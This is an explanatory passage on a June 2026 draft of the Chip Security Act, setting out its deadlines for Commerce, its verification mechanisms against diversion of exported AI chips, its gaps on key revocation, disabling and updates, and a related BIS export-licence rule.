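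Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is a June version of the Chip Security Act, and negotiators may have changed the details since. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. Exported AI chips would then need a mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted them. The options include on-site audits, timed location signals, and "attestations" that all the chips are accounted for. These attestations are statements by a trusted company, not messages signed by a chip.

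Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It would have to study the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, which Petrie and Aarne could not estimate for sealed enclosures. The first report would also recommend whether to offer buyers the reward mentioned above, relaxed export controls for chips that have the mechanisms.

Huizenga's text covers almost none of the responses to a compromise:

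- **Revocation.** No provision requires anyone to revoke a compromised chip's key or to stop accepting its reports. Commerce's final rule "may" require companies to report suspected diversion or tampering. The March version that Rehman quotes was firmer, since the rule had to include such a requirement.
- **Disabling.** The text states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, and names kill switches and geofencing as examples. This is not a ban, and the text leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers alone.
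- **Updates.** No provision sets a deadline for repairing a flaw. Commerce could require better mechanisms within two years of completing a later assessment, but only for chips at the time of their export or transfer. Chips that stayed with the same foreign owner could keep the old ones.

The text also exempts chips in the United States and would let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It gives no other country a signature or a vote.

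Commerce already requires export licences for many AI chips. These are legal permissions to ship goods, and the chips do not check them, so refusing a licence can stop a delivery but cannot disable a chip that has already arrived. A rule in force since 19 November extended the requirement to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.
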